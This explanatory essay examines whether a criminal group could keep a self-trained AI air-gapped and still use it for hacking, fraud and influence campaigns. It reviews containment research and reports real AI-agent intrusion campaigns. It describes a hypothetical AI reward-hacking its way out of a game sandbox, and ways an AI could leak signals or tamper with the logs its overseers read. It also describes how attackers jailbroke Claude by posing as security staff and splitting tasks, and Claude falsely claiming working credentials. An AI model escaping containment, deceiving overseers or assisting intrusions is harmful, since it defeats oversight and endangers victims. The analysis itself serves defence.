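# Can criminals keep a self-trained AI off the internet and still use it for cyberattacks and online crime?

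## What is an air-gapped AI, and why is it called safe but useless?

An air-gapped AI runs on computers with no wired or wireless connection to any outside network, so data gets in or out only when a person carries it, for example on a memory stick. Armed forces and industrial operators have long used air gaps to keep intruders out of sensitive computers. With a powerful AI, the gap is also meant to stop the AI itself from acting on anything outside.

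A criminal group might one day train a powerful AI without knowing how to make it safe, and might hope to protect itself by keeping the AI's computers offline. But the crimes it would most want the AI for, such as hacking, online fraud and covert influence campaigns, happen mostly over networks. The group therefore seems to have to choose between protecting itself from the AI and using it for these crimes.

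### Basic terms

A trained AI model consists of its weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An agent is an AI that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, sees the results and chooses its next step. If those tools reach outside systems with no person in between, the agent has a live connection.

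Alignment means making an AI's goals match what its developers intend. Developers shape those goals indirectly, through training, and a model that behaves well in training may still turn out to pursue something else. Containment means limiting what an AI can affect, whatever its goals are. An air gap is one form of containment. Another is a sandbox, a computing environment restricted by software, in which people run or test an AI. Some sandboxes use the operating system to block a program from all files and other resources except those on an approved list. A virtual machine goes further by running one operating system inside another, which limits the inner one's control of the hardware. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reviewed both kinds of sandbox and noted that researchers were still finding security flaws in each.

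The same paper gives an example of how a sandbox could fail even if the AI isn't hostile. In it, developers train a very capable AI to get the highest possible score in Super Mario. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and write the largest possible number into the score field. An AI trained only to maximize its score would treat such bugs as part of its environment. It might then discover that the program running the game can store larger numbers, so it could score even higher by breaking out of the game. After breaking out twice and earning a reward each time, it would be running code on an ordinary server, perhaps one that could reach the internet.

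How much a group knows about its AI depends on where the AI came from. A group that rents one sends its requests to a provider, which keeps the weights, can watch the traffic and can refuse a request or close the account. A group that downloads a model has no provider overseeing it, and some criminals already run downloaded models on their own machines. But other people have used and probed the same model, so the group has some idea of how it behaves. Nobody outside the group has tested a self-trained AI. The group can run its own tests, but Babcock and colleagues point out that the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

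### Why a small group might expect to train its own

Training a leading language model takes large data centres, which few criminal groups could buy or hide. But the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. Nanochat, a project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, the price of three hours on one machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to fitting the software to the chips and 8 to better training data, which multiply to 600.

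GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, so this alone offers a criminal group little, and much of the saving depends on data that other people collected and cleaned. Byrnes also doubts that algorithms improve as steadily as forecasters say. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Byrnes attributes most of that to two one-off changes, and estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of ten.

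The idea of a powerful AI in a basement also depends on somebody discovering a far more efficient kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that training an AI with the general abilities of a person from scratch, and running it at human speed, will take something like one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer. Once the method is known and developed, he thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could probably train a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people in essentially all domains). He adds in a footnote that training on a single gaming chip might take many months, so he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, which are still cheap and almost impossible to track.

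No such system exists. Byrnes says the method has yet to be discovered and is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

His main evidence is the human brain. He says the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units that start out more or less random and then learn. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to it. He infers that a fairly simple method for general intelligence exists. He thinks language models lack this method and compensate with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

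The hardware figure comes from Byrnes's earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>. If each signal is equivalent to one arithmetic operation, a computer needs at most about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to match the brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card performs 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Byrnes considers this upper limit very conservative. A laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it could simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. He expects that using the brain's method directly, without imitating its cells, would similarly take less computation, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he says he has no justification for that number.

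Byrnes gave 75% odds that one such gaming computer would be enough to run a human-level AI after some years of work on efficiency, but those odds don't cover training. For training, he relies on a comparison with people. Raising a child to be a competent engineer of twenty takes about twenty times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. An estimate extrapolated from language models puts the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million, and he has no good explanation for the gap. His argument therefore depends heavily on the savings in computation he assumes. A graphics card only as fast as a brain would need about twenty years to learn what a twenty-year-old knows.

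Memory is another weak point in Byrnes's estimate. He first estimated that an adult brain stores 10 gigabytes or less. In June 2024 he raised that limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised thousands of books, but he didn't change his odds. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, has argued that memory would raise the training requirement to around 1,000 GPUs, which would rule out most groups working from a basement.

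The most substantial objection to *Foom & Doom 1* comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in the comments beneath it. He expects weaker and less efficient versions of any new method to come first, on very large clusters of chips. He thinks someone with a much bigger cluster will have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, or train it partly to imitate human data, and either step would spread the advance over a longer period. Byrnes had cited AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and quickly surpassed human players, but Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more computing.

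Another commenter argues that natural selection works by small, useful steps, so the brain's method is probably a stack of separate innovations, perhaps twenty, each of which could be hard to find. Byrnes answers that a system with only some of these innovations would do nothing that language models cannot already do. Outsiders would therefore see nothing impressive until only 0 to 30 person-years of research remained before superintelligence. In 2026 he reviewed the history of language models and stood by this view, but called such analogies weak evidence either way.

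Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether a half-finished version of the new method would be worth using. If it would, large laboratories will probably have it first, and the world will have had some time to prepare before a criminal group gets it. Greenblatt's view that it would be useful seems more plausible, because few technologies have been worthless until their last component was in place. Byrnes also expected language models to remain a productivity aid comparable to a programmer's code editor, and they already do more than that. His estimate is still a reason not to dismiss the small group entirely. The group also wouldn't have to start from nothing, because he expects the weights of any powerful model to reach the dark web eventually, and training a finished model further takes far less computing than building one.

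### Why isolation appeals to such a group

If a criminal group does train a powerful AI, it will own a system whose goals it cannot check. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces his revised series, Byrnes still treats the alignment of brain-like AI as an unsolved technical problem and argues that recent progress in AI does not remove it. Much of the difficulty lies in designing the reward, the signal that defines success during training. Criminals working in private are unlikely to solve a problem that a whole research field has not solved.

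An air gap looks like a way round the problem. The group doesn't need to know what the AI wants, because the AI is disconnected whether it is loyal, indifferent or hostile. The group can set up the air gap in an afternoon with ordinary equipment, and anyone who has worked in computer security understands the principle. There is no comparable method for aligning an AI that the group could buy or copy.

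Babcock and colleagues are less optimistic, and count air-gapping among the measures that significantly burden developers. Developers lose the convenience of connected machines and may create unintended links when they work around technical problems. Computers also emit radio signals, which an AI could in principle use to send messages by adjusting its computation. Shielding against this exists, but mainly militaries use it.

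In their account, a proper container also keeps the AI from altering the logs and debugging information that its developers read, shuts the system down when it goes outside its limits, and lets the developers restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. An air gap alone does none of this, so a group that relies on one may know where its AI is but be unable to trust the information it reads about the AI's behavior.

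### The dilemma

The argument against relying on isolation is older than today's AI. Applied to crime, it has three premises:

1. An AI with no effect on the outside world is harmless and worthless.
2. Any channel that makes the AI useful can also carry harm.
3. Online crime needs wide and fast channels, which carry a lot of varied information with little delay.

A group that uses its AI for online crime therefore has to open the kind of channel through which the AI could do the most damage.

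The first premise is nearly true by definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine burying an AI's computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. They call such an AI "safe, but useless" in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010 about AI that exists entirely inside a simulated world. He argued that the system must have some effect on people to be useful or interesting, and that somebody must at least observe it, which already lets information out. He concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement is "impossible, or at least pointless".

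On the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that asking an AI to invent a new technology gives it many ways to influence the world, even if it never touches a network, because it can act through people who carry out plans they do not understand. Inspecting a superintelligence's plans would not help much. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to working out the purpose of a machine from an advanced alien civilisation that has a strong motive to deceive.

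Because a criminal group wants some kinds of harm, "harm" here has to mean damage the group did not order, whether to its own members, to its control over the AI, or on a scale nobody in the group intended. This makes the AI's output harder to inspect than it is for an honest developer. A drug company can be suspicious of anything dangerous in the output, but a criminal who asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) has to judge whether it is dangerous only in the way he requested.

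The third premise, unlike the others, is about how particular crimes work, and neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky and Soares had crime in mind. If a profitable crime needs only a few pages of text a week, the dilemma is weaker for that crime.

### How much the argument proves

The first two premises establish a trade-off between usefulness and safety, but not that every useful channel is equally dangerous. The second premise can seem stronger than it is, because a channel that "can carry harm" may carry very little.

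Channels out of an air-gapped AI differ in how much information they can carry and how well people can check the output. If the operators only let the AI pick one of four answers to each question, each answer carries two bits, so a thousand answers carry 250 bytes. The AI would need forty billion answers to send out a ten-gigabyte copy of itself. It could not easily escape this way, though it could still do damage by answering an important question falsely. A channel that delivers whole programs is riskier because a single program can contain instructions that nobody reads. People can check a password by trying it on the file it is meant to open, but a long piece of code may work as promised and also do something else.

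How capable the AI is also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a superintelligence whose inventions no human could understand. A criminal group might be content with a much weaker AI, no better than a good human specialist, and could then hope to understand most of what it produced. Similarly, Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world almost certainly would, but that isolation was more likely to work with earlier, weaker systems and remained a useful ideal even in an imperfect form.

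Babcock and colleagues turn the trade-off into a scale, based on what a containment measure costs the people who use it:

| Containment | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Light | Small, comparable to developing and using a software library |
| Medium | Noticeable compromises in the AI's performance or in how easy it is to develop |
| Heavy | Severe loss of performance, ease of development or usefulness |

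Keeping an off-switch within easy reach has almost no downside. Limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice questions is a heavy restriction because, although it would deal with the danger that the AI persuades someone to let it out, it would also remove most of the AI's value. The paper does not rate how heavy a restriction an air gap is, and for a criminal group that would depend on the AI's task. An air gap is a heavy restriction for an AI that is supposed to break into a company's network, but a considerably lighter one for an AI that drafts letters or studies stolen files.

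The paper also makes the best-developed case that containment is underrated. It argues that earlier proposals concentrated on heavy measures that competing developers would not adopt, and neglected lighter ones that would still lower the risk. It proposes several imperfect barriers in sequence, with alarms that let developers shut the AI down after it has broken the first and before it reaches the last. Supporters of containment add that even an incomplete barrier may buy time, while an AI whose goals are only partly right could be disastrous once it has power. Staff can also work in shifts, so that nobody spends long under the AI's influence, and operators can limit it to dry technical output.

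These are good reasons for a careful developer to take containment seriously, but they don't apply well to criminals. Layered barriers need skilled people to build and watch them, and alarms help only if someone is willing to stop a profitable operation when one goes off. Yudkowsky and Soares think even legitimate companies lack that willingness, because an AI with access to email and the web earns more money. They also say smaller actors tend to connect new AIs to every available tool as soon as they can.

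The containers Babcock and colleagues have in mind are also for testing, which succeeds if the developers learn something and nothing gets out. Criminals, however, make no money until something does get out. A group could therefore keep a strict air gap through months of training and experiments with tolerable drawbacks, and would face the full dilemma between safety and usefulness only when it put the AI to work.

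## Why does breaking into computer networks need a live connection?

Hacking is the clearest example of a crime that needs a fast channel that can carry a lot of information. An intruder starts out knowing little about which machines the target network contains, what software they run, which old passwords still work or whether anyone is watching, and all of this can change from one week to the next. The intruder finds out by trying things and seeing what comes back, and each result affects what to try next.

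The best-documented example of an AI doing this work is a spying campaign from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues hackers' methods, lists 26 techniques and variants for the campaign. Eleven of them gather information about the victim, such as which services are running or which accounts exist.

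### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder first looks for machines worth attacking. They can narrow the search by studying public records and leaked files without touching the victim's systems, but they must connect to the machines to learn which are running now and what is on them. In GTG-1002, people entered the name of a target and Claude explored its systems without further guidance. Claude catalogued hundreds of services at some victims and kept separate notes on each target.

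Breaking into a network depends on the details of the particular installation. Two companies may run the same program with different settings, so an exploit that works against one may fail against the other. Claude wrote exploits for weaknesses it had found, tried them, and judged from the responses whether the weaknesses were real. An attacker can do some of this testing on a private copy of the software, but the copy won't have the victim's settings.

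Untested exploits are often worthless. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits for these flaws then appeared online. None of them worked, but security researchers had to check each one. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) gives this as an example of language models producing large numbers of faulty exploits.

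The first machine an intruder enters rarely holds anything valuable. The rest of the network is mostly invisible from outside, so the intruder has to search again from inside. Claude collected passwords and digital certificates, tried them on internal systems and worked out which systems each one opened. Human criminals were already fast at this stage, taking an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move on from the machine they had entered, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026).

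Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an attack on a Greek government body in which later steps depended on what earlier ones found. The attackers were a Chinese-linked spying group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. The operator gave an AI agent a file of access keys taken from the organisation's mail server in 2022. Nobody could tell from the file whether the keys still worked, but they did, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. One user's sent mail contained settings for connecting to the organisation from outside, which no plan written beforehand could have relied on finding. The agent used those settings and a key from another leak to reach the internal network.

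An intruder usually leaves a backdoor, a hidden way back in. Claude created a backdoor account in one victim's database. The intruder then needs to know whether the backdoor still works, whether the defenders have noticed anything, and sometimes whether another hacker is already there. On one attacker's server, Google found scripts for removing rival hackers' backdoors.

Attackers can wait longest at this stage. Kaspersky, another security company, investigated attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which the intruders broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks.

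Stealing data also starts with a search, because attackers don't know what a database contains until they open it. In Anthropic's example, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, mapped the database, identified the accounts with the most privileges, downloaded the results and sorted them by value. It could have done the sorting on any computer after the download, but it needed access to the victim's system to choose what to copy.

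### Acting, observing and revising

At each of these stages, the attacker acts, observes the response, revises the plan and acts again. Some software that hackers use is built explicitly around this cycle, including Cairn, a free program that sets several AI agents to work on one problem. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes how these agents observe their surroundings, assess what they have learned, decide on a step and carry it out.

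Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched this happen through Cairn installations that their operators had left exposed on the internet. In one case described in Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main public application. They then searched records for other systems connected with the company and found a control panel open to the internet. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made the server behind it run their commands. The successful attack depended on a machine they hadn't known about when they started.

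Planning an intrusion in advance is a poor substitute for a live connection, because the plan has to cover every possible result of every step. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each can turn out in five ways, a complete plan needs 5<sup>10</sup> branches, or nearly ten million. An agent that sees each result makes ten decisions. Real intrusions need fewer branches, because many outcomes call for the same response and others end the attempt. But the number of branches still multiplies with each step, while an agent that sees the results has only one more decision to make.

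A fixed program can sometimes work without the cycle. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have infected enormous numbers of computers with nobody directing them. They try the same few methods everywhere and miss any computer where those fail. That suits a criminal who will take any victim, but not one who wants to get into a particular bank.

### Network access, tools and autonomy

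To run this cycle itself, an AI has to be an agent with a live connection, which takes network access, tools and autonomy together.

iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains how one widely used program supplies the tools and much of the autonomy. ARTEX contains no AI of its own. It is a harness, software that surrounds a language model and gives it a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. The operator chooses the model. A similar program, HexStrike AI, connects models to more than 150 security tools.

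The model doesn't have to run on the victim's computer. In the attacks that Kaspersky investigated, it planned each step on the attackers' own server and sent commands to an implant, a small program on the victim's machine that contained no AI and only carried out those commands. A self-trained AI could also stay in the group's basement, but it would need a connection to the implant to send commands and receive results.

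Each of the three requirements removes part of the air gap. Network access ends the physical separation. Tools let the AI act directly instead of only producing text for a person to act on. Autonomy removes the person who would have carried that text to another machine and could have read it first.

A group could grant only some of these. An AI with tools and autonomy but no network access could practise on copies of software but couldn't reach a victim. If it had network access but no tools, it could exchange messages with people but couldn't scan a network. The most tempting compromise is to grant access and tools but have a person approve every action.

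That compromise is hard to keep when an attack moves quickly. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a hacker working by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while attacks with ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). A person approving 1,500 commands an hour would have 2.4 seconds for each, and would soon either approve commands without reading them or slow the attack to a human pace.

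A lot of information also flows back. In a single intrusion with ARTEX, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. Agents tend to reread their own notes at every step, so there was probably far less new information, but it would still be more than a person could follow during the attack.

The combination of the three seems to matter more than skill in any one technique. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave GTG-1002 its highest possible risk score, 100, although the group had used about as many techniques as attackers with medium scores. The campaign stood out because an agent linked its stages together. The group mostly used free tools that security professionals use to test networks, and its own programming went into connecting them to Claude.

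### What people still decided in GTG-1002

People hadn't disappeared from this campaign. They chose the targets, and they talked Claude into taking part by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. After that, Anthropic names three main points at which they stepped in:

- approving the move from exploring a target to attacking it
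- authorising the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network
- deciding which data to take and keep.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the attacks. Two examples from its account show how the time was divided:

| Task | Claude's work | People's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness, writing an exploit and using it | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
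| Searching a database and extracting its contents | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several operations a second. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from this tempo and from patterns of activity, so it is an estimate of effort and doesn't measure who made the important choices. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude, and any work the group did elsewhere would raise the human share.

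Even so, the GTG-1002 campaign involved less human direction than an extortion scheme Anthropic had reported a few months earlier. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) reported that the attacker in that scheme used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, for nearly every step from finding vulnerable systems to setting the ransom. Anthropic says people still directed those operations closely. In the GTG-1002 campaign, they only gave occasional approvals.

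Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A live connection helps an AI catch its own false claims. An agent that can try a password on the victim's system will usually find out within seconds if it doesn't work, provided it interprets the response correctly. An isolated AI wouldn't find out until someone had carried the password out, tried it and reported the result.

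### The attacks of 2026

Over the following year, this way of working spread from a state-sponsored group to much less capable attackers. ARTEX appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July 2026 as a tool for testing networks. Its creator, known as Autumn-27, withdrew it in October because people were abusing it, but copies stayed in circulation. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Attackers had been using it since at least August, most often with Chinese models, especially those of the company DeepSeek, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

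One campaign in the alert took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike thinks one person, motivated by money, was probably behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reported that the attacker used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break in, and asked Claude to help find groups on the messaging app Telegram that might buy the data.

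IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that the attackers also tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service. Some accounts of the alert describe this as access to those customers, but the figure is not a count of confirmed breaches.

Vapor Panda, the group that attacked the Greek government body, began using ARTEX on 17 October. Over the next 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from one ARTEX controller. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's researchers, who said the agents pursued "multiple attack paths in parallel" and switched when one failed. A person still chose the targets and gave instructions at decision points.

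The number of these attacks that succeeded is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group continued working inside nine of the organisations. The company also told a news site that about 140 had been compromised, but it inferred some of these intrusions with only moderate confidence.

The operator whom Fagerland watched most closely used a much simpler method. From 25 September, this Chinese-speaking hacker sent agents against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In under a month the agents attacked more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100. Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost about $5,000, or around $4 for each site attacked and $50 for each one breached. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this figure is an estimate and doesn't come from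 a bill.

A successful break-in took about 23 hours, so a hundred of them took about 2,300 hours, or more than three months of round-the-clock work. This fitted into a few weeks because many agents worked at once. Eleven in twelve attempts failed, so the method is only worthwhile if a failed attempt uses few resources and the agents can move on by themselves.

The damage was smaller than one would expect from the number of breaches. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker had taken. The manufacturer Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacked site held only product support information. In most of these cases, there is evidence that the attacker got in but little evidence about the later stages of the attack.

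Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that the agents managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they arose. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion in which agents exploited 50 flaws and attack paths in one organisation. Sam Rubin, Unit 42's senior vice-president, said in IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* that human attackers would have needed a couple of weeks to do the same.

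In August 2026, attackers also exploited two newly disclosed flaws in software for managing office printers. The campaign began four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. The attackers had probably used AI to write the exploits and choose the targets. After breaking into a network, they gained access to a domain administrator's account, which controls the network's computers.

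| Attack | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Printer-software campaign | First foothold to domain administrator | Minutes |
| Fastest ARTEX intrusions in the FBI alert | First targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| Mandiant's password theft | Planning, building and running the campaign | Under 6 hours |
| Unit 42's case | Exploiting 50 flaws and attack paths | Within 10 hours |
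| Cairn campaign | One successful break-in | About 23 hours |
| Kaspersky's case | Installing the agent to controlling administrator accounts | 3 to 4 days |

These times cover different parts of an intrusion, so averaging them would not be very useful. Some are also record speeds. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that the FBI gave three hours as the fastest case, not a typical one.

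Kaspersky's slower case shows the effect of the cycle within a single attack. Once installed, the agent secured its position and examined the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved between machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour.

CrowdStrike studied four previously unknown attackers active between May and August 2026 and found that their AI agents often reached their goal within an hour. The least skilled of the four, who knew little about security, broke into government and private systems using Claude Code and 819 ready-made sets of instructions from a public collection, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026). A CrowdStrike press release (2026) also describes an agent that used a single flaw to take control of a group of servers and copy 726 databases without a person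 operating it.

Such attacks are also becoming more common. At the start of September, Meyers said CrowdStrike had tracked 26 in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). The company counted roughly 45 in September and 126 in October before the month ended. CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks and has been looking harder for them, which may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of the near-tripling from September to October.

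Investigators did not report an AI that the attackers had trained themselves in any of these cases. A user gives up no protection by connecting a rented model, because it already runs on a provider's networked computers. The figures therefore show how much an AI can do with a live connection, but not how badly the same attackers would have done without one.

Google's researchers also said that the attackers' new tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A patient spy might prefer to move slowly, but a criminal who leaves many traces has to finish before the defenders react.

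### How Google's assessment changed

During 2026, Google's threat researchers repeatedly revised their view of how much of an attack AI could run alone. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described AI mainly as a way for attackers to work more productively, for example in researching victims and writing malware. By May, the group saw a shift towards using AI on an "industrial scale". Its September report, which included the six-hour password theft, stated that the group had not yet seen fully autonomous pipelines used against real targets. In early November, one of its researchers, Rohit Nambiar, said there was still no evidence of hacking without human involvement.

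The report of 16 November described the first time Google had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no person in between. The evidence came from an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. When the makers of a popular web application announced a fix, the system compared the code before and after, worked out which flaw the fix had removed, wrote an exploit and launched it. It could then attack any site that hadn't yet installed the fix. Google's cloud security team summed up the trend as "human latency is leaving the attack chain", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes.

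Several news outlets overstated the finding by calling this the first fully autonomous cyberattack. The server also held stolen data and scripts for later stages of an intrusion, such as exploring a victim's network. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not establish that one of the system's own exploits had led to the theft. Google also did not show that the AI had run the later scripts. The software's makers had already fixed the flaws, and such flaws are easier to locate than zero-days, which are unknown to the maker. The operator described the project as a pilot in their notes.

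Fagerland goes further than Google. He believes that agents on the market can already carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human help, and CrowdStrike's case of the 726 databases supports this view. He and Google disagree partly over what counts as autonomous. The hacker in Fagerland's case chose the type of victim and wrote a short instruction, and the agents did the rest. Google was describing a system that keeps watching for new fixes and attacks without being told to each time.

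For a group with an air-gapped AI, this difference matters less than it seems, because both kinds of attack need the AI to reach the victim. If somebody had brought it the code, exploit_agent could have done much of its preparation on an isolated computer, including comparing two versions of a program and drafting an exploit.

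## Do fraud and influence operations need a live connection as much as hacking does?

Fraud and influence operations can depend less on a live connection than hacking does. An intruder needs the result of each command, which a computer returns within moments, to choose the next step. These schemes target people, who respond more slowly. Someone may open an email the day after it arrives, and an editor may take a week to accept an article. When replies are this slow, a criminal can write with an air-gapped AI, and the delay from having someone carry the text to a connected computer matters little.

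How long the next message can be delayed depends on the scheme. The times below are rough estimates of how long before the other person notices something odd, loses interest or moves on to another subject.

| Activity | How long the next message can wait | Usefulness of an air-gapped AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, articles and videos prepared in advance | Days or weeks | High |
| Text conversation with a victim | Minutes to hours | Moderate, if someone carries messages all day |
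| Accounts that react to news and to other users | Minutes to a few hours | Low, except for posts prepared in advance |
| Live phone or video call | A second or two | None during the call, though the AI can write a script beforehand |

### Messages written in advance

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the email to one person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, compared AI with human experts at this task. They recruited 101 volunteers, mainly through universities, who expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know that the researchers would record their clicks. Each volunteer received one of four kinds of email:

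| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly edited | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with a person checking and editing | 56% |

Human help made no measurable difference to how often people clicked on the AI's emails. The percentages correspond to 14 people clicking in each of the two AI groups. The comparison with the experts is less even, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored each message. The researchers also did not measure whether the clicks would have led to theft.

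The AI needed the internet for its research. It searched the web for each volunteer, usually read two to five sources, and compiled a profile, which was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. An air-gapped AI could only use the information somebody brought to it. When the researchers did the whole job by hand for four people, the research took about 23 minutes per person and the writing about 10. If a criminal did the research by hand and the AI only wrote the emails, the AI would save less than a third of the time.

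A group could avoid most of that work by using ordinary software to collect public information about many people, then carrying it to the AI all at once. The information would be a few days old, but people's jobs and interests rarely change that fast.

Having a person read the AI's emails before sending them reduces profit. In Heiding and colleagues' main results, a person spent an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds on each message, although their profit estimates use 4 minutes 24 seconds. For a criminal who could otherwise earn an average Russian wage, and with a middling assumption about how many clicks lead to money, they estimated a profit of $95 an hour without human help and $37 with it. An air gap doesn't itself force anyone to read the emails, because a memory stick can carry ten thousand as easily as ten. A group that sends them unread keeps most of the profit, but then nobody checks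 what the AI wrote.

Later studies also suggest that AI-written phishing works, though they measured different things. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that some of the 108 older volunteers in a California trial clicked on links in AI-written emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated emails generated from public social media data as realistic and not very suspicious. Weak personalisation was a problem in seven of the ten most suspicious emails, but in only two of the ten least suspicious. An isolated AI would therefore write less convincing emails if the group gave it little information about the targets.

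### Conversations over days or weeks

In romance-baiting, a criminal befriends or courts a victim by text for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them survivors of trafficking into scam compounds. They mapped one division of about 300 people in detail and found that 87% of its staff did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by typing from scripts.

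All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in their daily operations. Workers paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT and copy its suggested reply back into their chat with the victim. ChatGPT has no link to the victim, so the worker already carries messages between the two, as someone would have to with an air gap. Copying between two windows takes seconds, but an air gap would require the worker to move each message to another machine.

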